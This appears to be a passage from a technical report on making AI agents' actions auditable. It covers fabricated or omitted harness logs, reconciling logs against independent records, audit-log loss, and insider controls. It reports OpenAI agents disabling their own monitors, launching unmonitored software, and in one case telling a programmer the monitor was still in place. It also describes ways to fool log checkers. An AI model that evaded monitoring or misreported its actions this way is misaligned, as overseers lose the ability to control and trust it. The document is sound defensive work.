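Both hashes are correct for the entries in the record. The harness never hashed *e*₂, so its absence doesn't break the chain. The harness added the invented paragraph to the chain like any other entry.

A second log, kept outside the harness, exposed the fault in all 28 runs. Every message between aider and the model passed through a relay program (a proxy), which saved a copy in a separate database. Other software recorded which programs the agent started and which files it changed. A script compared the outside log with aider's own record and found 14 replies that were only in the outside log and 14 paragraphs that were only in aider's record.

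Reading the records closely is a poor substitute for this comparison. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 other records and asked readers to identify the altered copies. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Three human volunteers read each copy, and their majority vote flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Omissions leave a reader very little to notice. When the researchers asked Sonnet 5 directly whether the aider records were faithful, it doubted 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. It doubted all 14 with the invented paragraph, which described a test run that had left no output.

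The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent refuses the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the refusal. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 37 of 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the saved records, and 19 of 28 runs had at least one gap, though the records looked complete. The fix is to save the refused reply and the reason for refusing it. This is even more important in a monitoring log, because a refused call may be the one an investigator is looking for.

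### How far to trust the comparison

The 28 runs were an easy test because the researchers knew what was false. They then ran harder tests, in which the script read one unfamiliar record at a time.

| Test | Omissions and false entries found | Honest records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Records from five harnesses with a second model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Records from three harnesses with a third model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
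| The other two harnesses, same model and same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first row makes the method look better than it is. The script needs a list of exemptions because a harness writes some text of its own, such as error notices, and the researchers added to that list after seeing these records. With only the exemptions named in advance, the script would have flagged 37 of the 115 honest records. The second row is better evidence. In the third, the prepared scoring program could not read one harness's format properly, so the researchers corrected the count afterwards.

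The script also accepted any text that appeared anywhere in the outside log, a weakness that matters for any comparison of logs. A model that had the rules repeated genuine sentences in the wrong place, and all 35 of its attempts passed. A stricter version lets each logged message match only one entry, except for tool outputs that a harness stores twice. It caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

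A harness could also give the model and the record the same false information. Dai and colleagues built this case by changing failed test results to passes before either received them, so the copied messages also contained the false result. The log of programs still held the exit code, a number showing that the test had failed, and this exposed all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. An outside log therefore needs to cover what the agent did as well as what it sent and received.

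The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the outside log contains its exit code but not its text. The script does not check the prompts that the harness writes. The operator of the outside log could alter it, although for one set of runs the model's provider had its own copies of all 708 calls, and these matched the log exactly. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the researchers made only two of the five harnesses produce false records during a run. The proxy added only about a millisecond to each model call. The outside log took up 2.8 times as much space as the records it checked, or about 1.1 times without redundant copies.

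### Two histories that leave the same record

Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a general reason why a stronger seal on the agent's own log cannot solve this problem. For example, a firm might state that a person approved every email its agent sent, but two different histories would fit the agent's log.

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |
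| Emails a person approved | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
| Emails in the agent's log | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* |
| Is the firm's statement true? | Yes | No |
| Emails in the mail gateway's log | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b*, *c* |

An auditor who reads only the agent's log needs a rule that turns the log into a finding. Call the rule *V* and the two logs *L*₁ and *L*₂. Because *L*₁ = *L*₂,

*V*(*L*₁) = *V*(*L*₂)

A rule that is never wrong has to answer "undecidable" for both histories, because "supported" would be wrong for History 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong for History 1. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not change this, because the firm can apply all of them to a log that never contained *c*.

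The argument extends to any claim that every action complied with a policy. If a forbidden action could always have taken place without changing any independent record, no sound rule can classify the claim as supported. Disproving such a claim is much easier. For example, if the policy requires approval for every email, a single email with no approval in a complete record of approvals is enough.

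The proof rests on a model with three main assumptions.

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never logs an action it did not take.
- A second writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records everything that passes through it.
- The audited party cannot alter or forge the second writer's records.

The fabricated paragraphs in the aider experiment show that a harness can break the first assumption. The agent's log still cannot establish what happened, because allowing for invented entries only increases the number of histories that fit it. The disproof now needs more evidence too. If the log may contain invented emails, the auditor needs the gateway's record to show that the unapproved email was sent.

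A second writer is necessary but not sufficient. If the agent can reach another mail service, it can send *c* from there, and both logs will again contain only *a* and *b*. The logs can support the claim only if no email can bypass the gateway. An enforcement point also needs this property, which is called complete mediation.

This standard is arguably too strict, because auditors rarely demand certainty. Zhao's result covers only rules that are never wrong, and it doesn't address sampling or which errors are large enough to matter. A log from a well-tested program that isn't built to hide events is still evidence, and it may be enough for minor actions. Its weight as evidence depends on how often such programs lose events. In one set of runs, SWE-agent lost 9% of its tool calls, though no one was trying to hide them.

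### Three emails in one log and four in another

Zhao works through an invented case with the same structure. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the file through an authorization server before any email with an attachment leaves the firm. The auditor has March 2026 logs written by the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway. The agent's log has a valid hash chain and valid signatures, but it contains only three outgoing emails with attachments, while the gateway's log contains four.

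| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Names an approval | Holds that approval, for the same recipient and file | Complied |
| Second | Shows only a "yes" in the chat window | Has a complete log with no approval | Violated the policy |
| Third | Names no approval | Lost its log for that hour | Undecidable |
| Fourth | Has no entry | Holds no matching approval | Undecidable |

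The second email alone disproves the firm's claim that it followed the policy all month. The third does not count as a violation, because the approval may have been in the lost log. Losing that log is a separate record-keeping failure.

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have lost the entry, or an employee may have used the agent's mail account. The email therefore does not prove that the agent evaded its log. The gateway records only the account. If it also recorded which program had connected, the auditor could tell an employee's email from the agent's. Giving the agent an account that nobody else can use would also help.

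The right second writer depends on whose claim is in question. The agent doesn't control the ticket company's gateway, so the gateway's log can be used to check the agent. If a customer doubts the company itself, the payment provider is independent but the gateway is not, because the company runs it.

| Action | Possible second writer | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting accounts | The database's own audit log | Changes to the database's files from outside the database |
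| Paying refunds | The payment provider's statement | Refunds in the form of vouchers |
| Sending emails | The company's mail gateway | Messages through a web service |
| Running commands | The audit log of the machine's operating system | What other machines do in response |

### From capture to storage

Even an honest second writer can lose events. Researchers have measured this most thoroughly in operating system audit logs, which record system calls (the requests programs make to open files, start other programs or use the network). Each entry passes through four stages.

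1. **Capture.** The operating system creates an entry if its audit rules cover the call.
2. **Buffer.** The entry waits in memory with others.
3. **Collector.** A separate program takes entries from the buffer and writes or sends them.
4. **Storage.** A disk or another machine keeps them.

Many events are lost at the first stage because nobody chose to record them. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) compared the system calls in 164 published demonstrations of attacks on the Linux kernel with seven sets of audit rules from security standards, a Microsoft product and earlier research. The best set would have recorded 15.4% of an attack's calls on average. Five of the seven would have recorded nothing for more than 40% of the attacks.

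The obvious remedy is to record every system call, but this can add a lot of overhead. When Linux's standard audit system did so for Memcached, a program that stores data in memory for fast access, it added 261% overhead and produced 2.2 gigabytes of logs in a minute. Administrators therefore record fewer calls, and the log doesn't show which ones they left out.

At the second stage, the buffer overflows if entries arrive faster than the collector removes them. Zhao and colleagues choose the size of Nitro's buffer with a simple calculation. Each of *N* processor cores fills a small buffer of size *S* and passes it on every *t* seconds. A shared buffer collects these and empties every *T* seconds, so it has to hold at least

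*T* × *N* × *S* / *t*

If 36 cores each transfer up to 32 kilobytes every 0.2 seconds and the shared buffer empties once a second, the buffer must hold 1 × 36 × 32 / 0.2 = 5,760 kilobytes, or just under 6 megabytes. Nitro uses 64 megabytes, which leaves room for delays in the collector. The extra space doesn't help if one core produces more than 32 kilobytes in 0.2 seconds, because that core's own buffer overflows first.

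A program can also produce events so fast that the audit system either stops recording or stalls the whole machine. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*. Their remedy is to give each program its own logging resources, so that a busy program slows only itself. They report that this also slowed applications 6.3% less on average than Sysdig, an existing tool. The ticket company can apply the same idea by giving each agent its own log buffer and making an agent wait when its buffer is full. Dropping entries instead would let an agent work unrecorded by being busy.

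A crash erases the entries still in the buffer and may leave the last entry half written. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) points out that tamper-evident logs often raise a false alarm after a crash, because the entries in storage no longer match the cryptographic tags. An administrator who has seen many of these false alarms may not investigate one caused by real tampering.

The order in which the gateway acts and writes to the verdict log determines what kind of error a crash can cause. If the gateway pays a refund and then writes the entry, a crash in between leaves a payment without a record. If it writes the entry first, the crash leaves a record of a payment that may not have happened. The second error is preferable because someone can check whether the payment went through. The gateway can write "about to pay refund 7001" beforehand and "paid" afterwards, so that staff can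 investigate any entry without a result. For changes to its own database, the company can put the log entry and the change into one transaction, so that the database keeps both or neither.

### Shortening the time at risk

An intruder who takes over the operating system can delete any log entries still in memory. The number at risk is the rate at which the machine produces entries multiplied by the delay before they are safe. In the test by Gandhi and colleagues, Memcached made more than 66,000 system calls a second on each core. At that rate, a delay of 100 milliseconds exposes 6,600 entries per core, and 15 milliseconds exposes 990.

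Saving every entry immediately would remove the delay, but sending entries one at a time is slow. Over a USB 3.0 connection, Ahmad and colleagues could store 12,000 blocks of 512 bytes a second when they sent them individually and 489,000 when they sent 2,000 together. Their system, HardLog, therefore makes the machine wait only before a program starts or changes its permissions, steps that attackers usually need at some point. The machine proceeds once a separate device has stored all entries so far. Other entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds. The device accepts new entries but doesn't let the machine erase old ones.

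Fifteen milliseconds may still be too long, because Gandhi and colleagues found that a simple attack could overwrite a chosen location in memory in about five. Their design, OmniLog, uses protections built into common processors to reserve memory that the operating system cannot touch. It copies each log entry there before the event goes ahead and writes the entry to disk later, even if the machine restarts in the meantime.

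Both designs need special hardware features or changes to the operating system. Mishra and Sekar's *Sealing the Window* presents WinSeal, which runs on standard Linux and sends entries straight to a locked-down server.

| System | What it needs | Delay before an entry is safe | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardLog | A separate device and a modified kernel | None for critical events, up to 15 ms for others | 6.3% |
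| OmniLog | Isolated memory and a modified system | None | 3.2% on Arm processors, 3.6% on x86 |
| WinSeal | Standard Linux and a remote server | Usually 0.7 to 5 ms, always under 10 | 9.5%, or 15% with tamper detection |

The slowdowns were measured in different tests, and WinSeal's tests made especially heavy use of system calls, so the figures in the table can't be used to rank the designs. WinSeal also depends on its network connection. If the connection drops for half a second, entries pile up on the machine and stay exposed. Its tamper detection covers such periods, but it can show only that entries disappeared and can't recover them.

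None of these systems can ensure that new events are logged accurately once the intruder has full control, because the intruder can then stop the operating system from recording anything or make it record false events. From then on, the company depends on records written by other machines, such as those of the database and the payment provider.

The ticket company's gateway has an easier task than an operating system. At 100 verdicts a second, a delay of 15 milliseconds puts one or two entries at risk, and the gateway has time to save each one before it acts.

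### Counters and "nothing to report" messages

The cheapest way to detect lost entries is to number the events. The gateway gives each call the next number as soon as it arrives, before the entry goes into any buffer. If the stored log contains numbers from *a* to *b* and has *n* entries, then

(*b* − *a* + 1) − *n*

entries are missing. A log that runs from 501 to 900 and has 397 entries has lost three.

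Numbering entries also helps keep a cryptographic log verifiable after a loss. In some earlier designs, each key or tag depended on the one before, so losing one entry made it impossible to verify any later one. WinSeal derives each entry's key from the entry's number, so the auditor can still verify entry 504 if 503 is missing.

A counter cannot reveal a loss at the end of the log, because no number follows the missing entries. The gateway can make such a loss detectable by including the last number it issued in the heartbeat it writes every minute.

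| What the auditor receives | What it means |
|---|---|
| 501, 502, 504 | Entry 503 is missing. |
| 501, 502, 503, then silence | The gateway may be idle or broken. |
| 501, 502, 503, then "nothing new, last number 503" | The gateway is idle. |
| 501, 502, 503, then "nothing new, last number 507" | Four entries are missing. |
| 501, 502, 503, then 1, 2 | The gateway has restarted, and entries after 503 may be missing. |

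The gateway can avoid the doubt in the last row by saving its counter to disk, as it already does with the numbers of used verdicts. It should also send heartbeats by the same route as ordinary entries, because heartbeats sent separately can keep arriving while the buffer drops everything else.

A counter detects the loss of an event only if the gateway has already numbered it. A refund that bypasses the gateway never gets a number and leaves no gap in the sequence, so the log with 400 refunds could pass every check.

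### Reconciling two records

To find the missing refund, the auditor has to compare the gateway's log with the payment provider's statement, item by item and in both directions. The following hypothetical example covers one afternoon.

| Refund | Gateway's log | Provider's statement | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7001 | Allowed, €40 | Paid, €40 | Nothing |
| 7002 | Allowed, €60 | No payment | The provider may have rejected the refund or not yet paid it, or the entry may be false. |
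| 7003 | Blocked, €25 | Paid, €25 | The "block" did not take effect. |
| No number | No entry | Paid, €90 | An employee may have paid it by hand, or a call may have bypassed the gateway. |

Both records contain three refunds, so comparing the counts would not reveal a discrepancy. Comparing the totals would, because the gateway allowed €100 and the provider paid €155, but it would not show which refunds to investigate. Checking each log entry against the statement finds the discrepancies for 7002 and 7003, but finding the €90 payment requires checking each payment on the statement against the log.

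The comparison works best if the gateway sends its reference number with each refund and the provider prints that number on the statement. Without a shared number, the auditor has to match amounts and times, which fails when ten customers each get €40 back for the same cancelled concert. Each log entry may match only one payment, because otherwise a single entry could account for all ten. The company also has to allow for delays, since a refund at 23:59 may appear on the next day's statement.

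Two records can even suggest how many events are missing from both. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If *m* events are in both records, *x* only in the first and *y* only in the second, and each record loses events at random and independently of the other, then the number missing from both is about

*x* × *y* / *m*

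With 9,960 events in both records, 30 only in the gateway's log and 10 only in the provider's statement, the estimated number missing from both is 0.03, so accidental losses have probably not removed any refund from both. The estimate assumes that nobody deliberately avoids both records, for example by paying a refund as a voucher.

### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets the recording requirement for high-risk systems. In July 2026, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the requirement to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that cleans up a ticket seller's test accounts would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could.

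As Zhao points out, Article 12 requires logging but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who has to write them. A company could therefore log events automatically and still be unable to show that a person approved every email.

Two technical standards may fill in some of the detail, but neither was final in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, reached stage 50.20, the vote on the final draft, on 28 August. The European draft prEN 18229-1, whose first part deals with logging, was listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September.

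The IETF's AIMS draft on agent identity is more specific, requiring tamper-evident audit records with seven mandatory fields. These include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log with only these fields could show that the agent sent an email but not where it went. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries also worked on a set of international AI safety research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. The accompanying guidance on agents lists auditability as one of ten principles for managing them. It is a non-binding statement of scientific consensus.

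Zhao proposes that future guidance require a named second writer for every kind of consequential action, along with regular reconciliation. The second record should contain only the fields that the check needs, because a full copy of every email would create a new privacy risk. Companies can adopt the proposal without waiting for a standard, provided that they first state their claims precisely enough to check. The ticket company might replace "our monitor approves every refund" with a claim that names four things:

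- **Policy:** the refund rules, version 3
- **Scope:** every refund from the agent's payment account in November
- **Records:** the gateway's verdicts and the payment provider's statement
- **Decision rule:** the claim fails if any payment lacks an earlier "allow" for the same customer and amount, and stays undecided if either record has a gap

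## People and AI agents who can change the path

A claim about refunds and verdicts holds only while nobody changes the refund rules, the gateway's settings or the list of people who receive alerts. Somebody at the ticket company needs the right to change each of these, and can use it to make a correct verdict useless without forging a signature or breaking a hash chain. An insider is a person or program with legitimate access to part of the verdict path. Some insiders are dishonest, and others are busy, tired of false alarms or sure they are fixing something.

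### Four human cases

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up unauthorised positions of about €50 billion, more than the bank's own market value. Closing them cost €4.9 billion. The bank's inspectors later counted about 75 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. They found that control staff had mostly followed their procedures. Staff asked for an explanation and closed the alert when they received one, without checking further. Managers who heard of problems did not step in.

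The failure came after the alerts were delivered. Several departments received them, but none added them up. The bank could have counted alerts per trader, sent the third in a month to someone outside the trading desk, and required staff to confirm each explanation with someone other than the trader. France's banking regulator fined the bank €4 million in 2008 for serious gaps in its controls. French courts convicted Kerviel, who maintained that his superiors had known. But in 2016 an appeal court in Versailles set the damages he owed at €1 million instead of the full €4.9 billion, because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss.

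On 20 April 2010, gas from the well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. That July, the rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified to a joint inquiry by the US Coast Guard and the Interior Department that the general alarm had been in an "inhibited" mode for about a year. In this mode, a sensor that detected fire or gas still set off a warning on the control panels, but the general alarm sounded only if someone on the bridge pressed a button. Williams said that managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the setting was deliberate and followed accepted maritime practice.

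With this setting, the alarm no longer sounded automatically when a sensor detected danger, and a person had to decide whether to sound it in the middle of an emergency. An automatic alarm might not have saved the 11 who died, because they were working close to the blowout. Transocean also had a problem to solve, because people stop reacting to an alarm that is usually false. It could have replaced the unreliable sensors, or had the alarm sound automatically when two sensors detected danger.

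Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at a networking equipment maker that news reports identified as Ubiquiti. In December 2020, he used his administrative access to copy gigabytes of the company's confidential data, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. To hide this, he altered the log retention policies, which set how long the company kept its logs. While on the team repairing the damage, he posed as an anonymous attacker and demanded about $1.9 million from the company. Sharp pleaded guilty, and in May 2023 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

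The record was the part that failed, because one of the people it described could shorten how long it was kept. Investigators were lucky that an internet outage at Sharp's home exposed his network address during the theft, as the same office recounts in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*. A copy of the logs in an account he could not administer would have been a more reliable source of evidence.

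A dismissal is also a verdict that someone may no longer use the company's systems. On 18 February 2025, a contractor that hosted data for US government agencies dismissed two brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) describes what followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 4:50 p.m. | The company dismisses both brothers and disables Sohaib's account and remote connection. |
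| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails. Muneeb connects. |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb begins deleting a government agency's database. |
| 4:58 p.m. | Muneeb deletes a production database of the Department of Homeland Security. |
| 5:52 p.m. | Muneeb has deleted about 96 databases. |

This is one deletion every 35 seconds for almost an hour. The company had made the same decision about both brothers but carried it out for only one. An employer can prevent this by closing every account from a single list before the dismissal meeting, then trying each account to confirm it no longer works.

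The timeline was still an allegation when the grand jury approved it. Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted Sohaib of charges related to the deletions, and the department announced that he would be sentenced on 9 September. The department's case page, updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but does not specify which brother it is for.

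### What OpenAI's agents did

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) covers an October 2026 report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine coding work had weakened its monitoring. In one case, findings were recorded but no one was alerted. OpenAI did not consider the incidents its most severe, according to *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle.

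OpenAI is weighing two explanations for why its agents disabled their safety monitors, but has established neither. The agents may have been excessively persistent, treating the monitor as one more thing to adjust in order to finish a task, or the models may tend to avoid monitoring. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the company as writing, "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior."

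OpenAI is developing evaluations to find out whether its models tend to avoid monitoring. One way to distinguish this tendency from persistence would be to give agents two sets of tasks. In one set, a monitor obstructs the work. In the other, the obstacle is equally obstructive but harmless, such as a code formatting checker. If agents switch off both about equally often, persistence is enough to explain the behaviour. If they switch off the monitor far more often, or do so when it isn't in their way, a tendency to avoid monitoring becomes more likely.

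Whether an agent is merely persistent or tends to avoid monitoring matters for training and instructions. A clear rule against changing monitoring settings should help with the first kind, but the second might find a route the rule does not cover. The distinction matters less for the design of the verdict path, because neither kind can change a setting without write access to it.

### Settings the monitored party cannot write

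Suppose the ticket company's agent also maintains the refund program's code, and the address for alerts is in a file in the same project. If somebody asks the agent to tidy up the project, it could remove the address in the process. The company should move the file to a separate store that neither the agent nor the developers who direct it can write to. The monitor can then accept only settings that the security team has signed.

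The restriction has to cover both the setting and whatever determines it. A locked file gives no protection if the agent can replace the program that reads it, or if the agent's machine holds an administrator's credential, like the token that the PocketOS agent found.

Sharp's case supports the same measure for logs. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, he had the credentials because he was the company's cloud administrator, so he could reach the retention settings without anyone making a mistake. Some cloud storage services offer a lock that prevents everyone, including the account owner, from shortening a retention period once it has begun. The lock also preserves mistakes, including personal details logged by accident.

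Repairs also take longer when fewer people can make them. If a faulty alert rule stops all refunds on a Saturday, the developer on duty may understand the fault but lack permission to fix it. Locking the settings only moves the power to change them to the security team, so the company still needs protection against a member of that team.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties divides a sensitive job among several people so that nobody can both do something harmful and hide it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 design principles include a version of this idea. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys. The ticket company could divide the work on its verdict path as follows.

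| Duty | Who has it | Who should not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Directing the refund agent | Customer service | Anyone who can change the monitor |
| Changing the monitor's rules | Security team | Customer service and the agent |
| Keeping the second copy of the log | Outside auditor | Anyone who can change the gateway |
| Investigating a suspicious change | Someone who could not have made it | Everyone with the access that made the change possible |

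Sharp's employer lacked the separation in the last row. It put Sharp, who had access to the stolen data, on the team repairing the breach. The company had no reason to suspect him in particular at the time, so the rule should depend on access rather than suspicion. The drawback is that the people who know a system best often have to stay out of the investigation, except to answer questions.

Separated duties tend to merge again when people change jobs. Kerviel worked in the part of the bank that processes and checks trades before he became a trader. A company can remove an employee's old permissions on the day of a transfer, but the employee still knows how the checks work. Small companies can also have too few people to separate the duties. The ticket company has three administrators, so it cannot fill every row from its own staff and would have to pay an outsider to hold the log copy.

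Agents can take on duties much faster than people do. A single agent with tools for writing code, releasing it and answering alarms has three roles that many companies give to separate teams. Dividing the roles among three agents with separate accounts limits what each can access, but agents running on the same model may all make the same mistake.

Collusion defeats the separation. The Akhter brothers worked for the same contractor, and the U.S. Department of Justice charged them with conspiracy. According to the indictment, Muneeb told Sohaib that he was still connected. Requiring one brother to approve the other's work would have given their employer hardly any protection.

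### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, the enforcement point refuses a change until a second person approves it. The ticket company might require this for deleting a whole database, changing the monitor's rules or removing an alert recipient. Like any other verdict, the approval must be bound to the exact change. At the Akhters' employer, one valid account was enough to delete about 96 databases. A two-person rule in the database server would have stopped the first deletion, as long as the account could not switch the rule off.

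How much a second approver helps depends on whether they catch what the first one missed. Let *m* be the chance that the first approver misses a harmful change, and *s* the chance that the second then misses it too. The chance that both approve it is

*m* × *s*

With an *m* of 10%, some invented values of *s* give the following results.

| Second approver | *s* | Harmful changes that get through |
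|---|---|---|
| Reads every change independently and misses 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Reads half of them and approves the rest unread | 55% | 5.5% |
| Is an agent on the same model as the first, and repeats 80% of its misses | 80% | 8% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 10% |

Approving without reading, or rubber-stamping, therefore removes most of the benefit long before it becomes universal. Reviewers also drift into it easily, because nearly every change is harmless and a refusal annoys a colleague. Approval times give some warning, since somebody who approves a 400-line change in three seconds has not read it. The company can also keep the number of requests down by requiring review only for changes that affect monitoring. If its staff make 40 changes a week and each takes a second person ten minutes to read, reviewing all of them takes almost seven hours. If only five affect monitoring, reviewing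 those takes 50 minutes, and the reviewer is more likely to pay attention.

Two AI agents that approve changes don't get bored, but they can make the same mistakes if they use the same model. For example, if the model misinterprets a threshold where a higher number means fewer alerts, both agents may approve a change that turns most alerts off. Using different models helps, as it does when there are several monitors. For the riskiest changes, one approver should be a person who reads the change itself, because a summary by the agent that proposed it may be wrong. Bybit's signers needed a second view for the same reason.

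If the two approvers are colluding, no value of *m* or *s* matters, because every harmful change they want gets through. The company can make this harder by having the gateway choose the approver at random. Suppose two of ten administrators are working together. When one of them asks for a change, the chance that the gateway picks the other is 1 in 9. But if the requester may withdraw a request and submit it again, the chance of getting the accomplice at least once in *k* attempts is

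1 − (8/9)ᵏ

After six attempts this is about 51%, so the gateway should assign resubmitted requests to the same approver and notify the security team of withdrawals.

### Alerts by independent routes

If an alert goes to only one recipient by one route, a single change can stop it. If the ticket company's monitor also alerts the outside auditor, the auditor will still be alerted after somebody removes the on-call administrator from the list. Similarly, OpenAI can send its monitoring alerts to a system that the developer's team runs, so the team can find out about a problem even if the agent's software ignores the error that follows a block.

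Two routes are independent only if no single setting controls both. If one file lists the administrator and the auditor as recipients, one edit can remove both. The auditor's server can avoid this by fetching new alerts from the monitor every five minutes, so the monitor doesn't need to list the auditor as a recipient. If the monitor stops responding, the auditor's server raises an alarm.

Extra routes also mean extra recipients, and each may assume that another is dealing with the problem. It is better to make one person responsible for each alert and to involve the next person only if the first has not dealt with it within, say, 15 minutes.

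Société Générale's experience shows the limit of this defence. More routes would have brought its alerts to more people, but those who already received them accepted the trader's explanations. Staff also need time to check each alert properly. If the ticket company's monitor sends 50 alerts a day and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes more than eight hours. One administrator with other duties will start closing alerts unread, or ask for a quieter setting, as the managers on the Deepwater Horizon reportedly did. Reducing false alarms therefore helps protect the path as well as saving time.

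### Notice of every change to monitoring

Approval delays a change, so companies will not want it for every small adjustment. A notice is less of a burden. Whenever somebody changes a monitoring setting, the store that holds the settings notifies a person who did not make the change. The notice should come from the store because the party that made the change may describe it wrongly. The Korea Times reports that in one of the OpenAI cases, the agent told the human programmer that it had not removed its monitor.

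A useful notice describes the effect of the change, such as "Since 14:05, no person has received alerts about refunds above €500." A busy reader will skip "Line 48 of the alert settings has changed," even though it is accurate. The monitor can also include a hash of its current settings in each heartbeat, so that a change made by an unexpected route shows up even if the store never sends a notice.

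A single notice is easy to forget, so the company should repeat it every day until somebody restores the setting or formally accepts the change. The notice also has to reach someone with the authority to reverse the change. On the Deepwater Horizon, Williams knew the crew had inhibited the alarm and testified he had asked about it, but the alarm stayed inhibited.

Notices arrive after the change has taken effect, so a fast agent can do a lot of work under weaker monitoring before anyone reacts. The company can limit this by requiring approval before a change that weakens monitoring takes effect, while letting a change that strengthens it take effect at once with a notice. Changes that are hard to classify should also wait for approval, such as replacing the monitor's language model with a newer one that may be better at some judgements and worse at others.

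### Emergency overrides

Every protection described so far can hinder urgent repairs. During Cloudflare's outages in 2025, the company's own security systems kept staff from using tools they needed. An emergency override, often called "break glass" access, lets a person bypass a control for a short time. Without an official override, staff under pressure may keep an unofficial one that nobody reviews, such as a shared administrator password.

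For the ticket company, an override of the monitor could work in five steps.

1. An administrator gives a reason and chooses what to override, for example refunds for one cancelled concert.
2. The gateway sets an end time, at most 60 minutes later.
3. It immediately notifies a second person through a separate route.
4. The monitor keeps judging actions, and the log keeps its verdicts, although a "block" no longer stops these refunds.
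5. The next working day, somebody who did not use the override compares the reason with what happened.

The end time is the most valuable of these. Ten one-hour overrides a year leave the company without blocking for ten hours. If an administrator forgets to end one override and nobody notices for 90 days, the company goes without blocking for 2,160 hours. The alarm on the Deepwater Horizon was inhibited through an ordinary setting, but this worked like an override with no end time, and by Williams's account it lasted about a year.

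An override that expires during a repair can bring the original fault back. The gateway should warn the administrator ten minutes before the override expires and allow an extension if a second person agrees. Because the second person may be unreachable, the company has to decide beforehand whether to make the initial override longer or accept a possible interruption. The better choice depends on how much harm an unblocked action could do.

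Reviews become less careful over time, much as approvals do. If staff use the override every week, it has become the normal way of working, and the reviewer will sign whatever arrives. The remedy is to fix the rule that keeps forcing people to use it. Only people should be able to override the monitor, and the credential they need should be on a device the agent cannot reach. Otherwise, a persistent agent that cannot finish its task would have an official way around the monitor and could give a plausible reason for using it.

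### Monitoring that new work inherits

An agent can start a helper agent, a scheduled job or a new server. If the monitor covers only the original agent, any work that agent delegates goes unmonitored. The Korea Times reported that OpenAI found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, which exposed a gap in its oversight. Inheritance closes this gap by making new work start under monitoring automatically.

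The agent that starts the work should not have to remember to add the monitor. The ticket company can have its launcher, the service that starts programs on its machines, register each new program with the monitor and block any program it cannot register. The credential service then gives database access only to registered programs, so a program started another way can run but cannot reach customers' accounts.

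The launcher should take the monitoring settings from the company's central store. If it copied them from the parent agent, a parent left in trial mode would pass that mode on to every helper. A helper should not automatically get its parent's permissions. For example, a helper that only reads event descriptions should have the monitoring that applies to its parent but not the parent's right to issue refunds. An approval given to the parent should not extend to the helper either.

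The company can check for unmonitored programs by comparing its cloud provider's list of running programs with the monitor's list. If the provider lists 64 programs and the monitor lists 61, at least three are running without monitoring.

Inheritance can overload the monitor and delay its verdicts. If each of 50 agents starts three helpers, the monitor has to cover 200 programs instead of 50. The launcher may therefore have to limit the number of helpers. Inheritance also doesn't cover work that an agent hands to another company's service, because the ticket company doesn't control the launcher there. For that work, the ticket company can only restrict what the agent may send out and which outside services it may use.

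### How far an agent resembles a human insider

The comparison between people and AI agents works best for access. The contractor's server carried out Muneeb Akhter's commands because his account was still valid. For the same reason, a gateway will accept changes from an agent that holds an administrator's credential. Removing the access works in both cases, whatever the motive. Two of the human cases also largely involved people who meant no harm. The control staff at Société Générale followed their procedures, and the managers on the rig wanted the crew to sleep. An agent that weakens monitoring to finish a task may have more in common with them than with Sharp.

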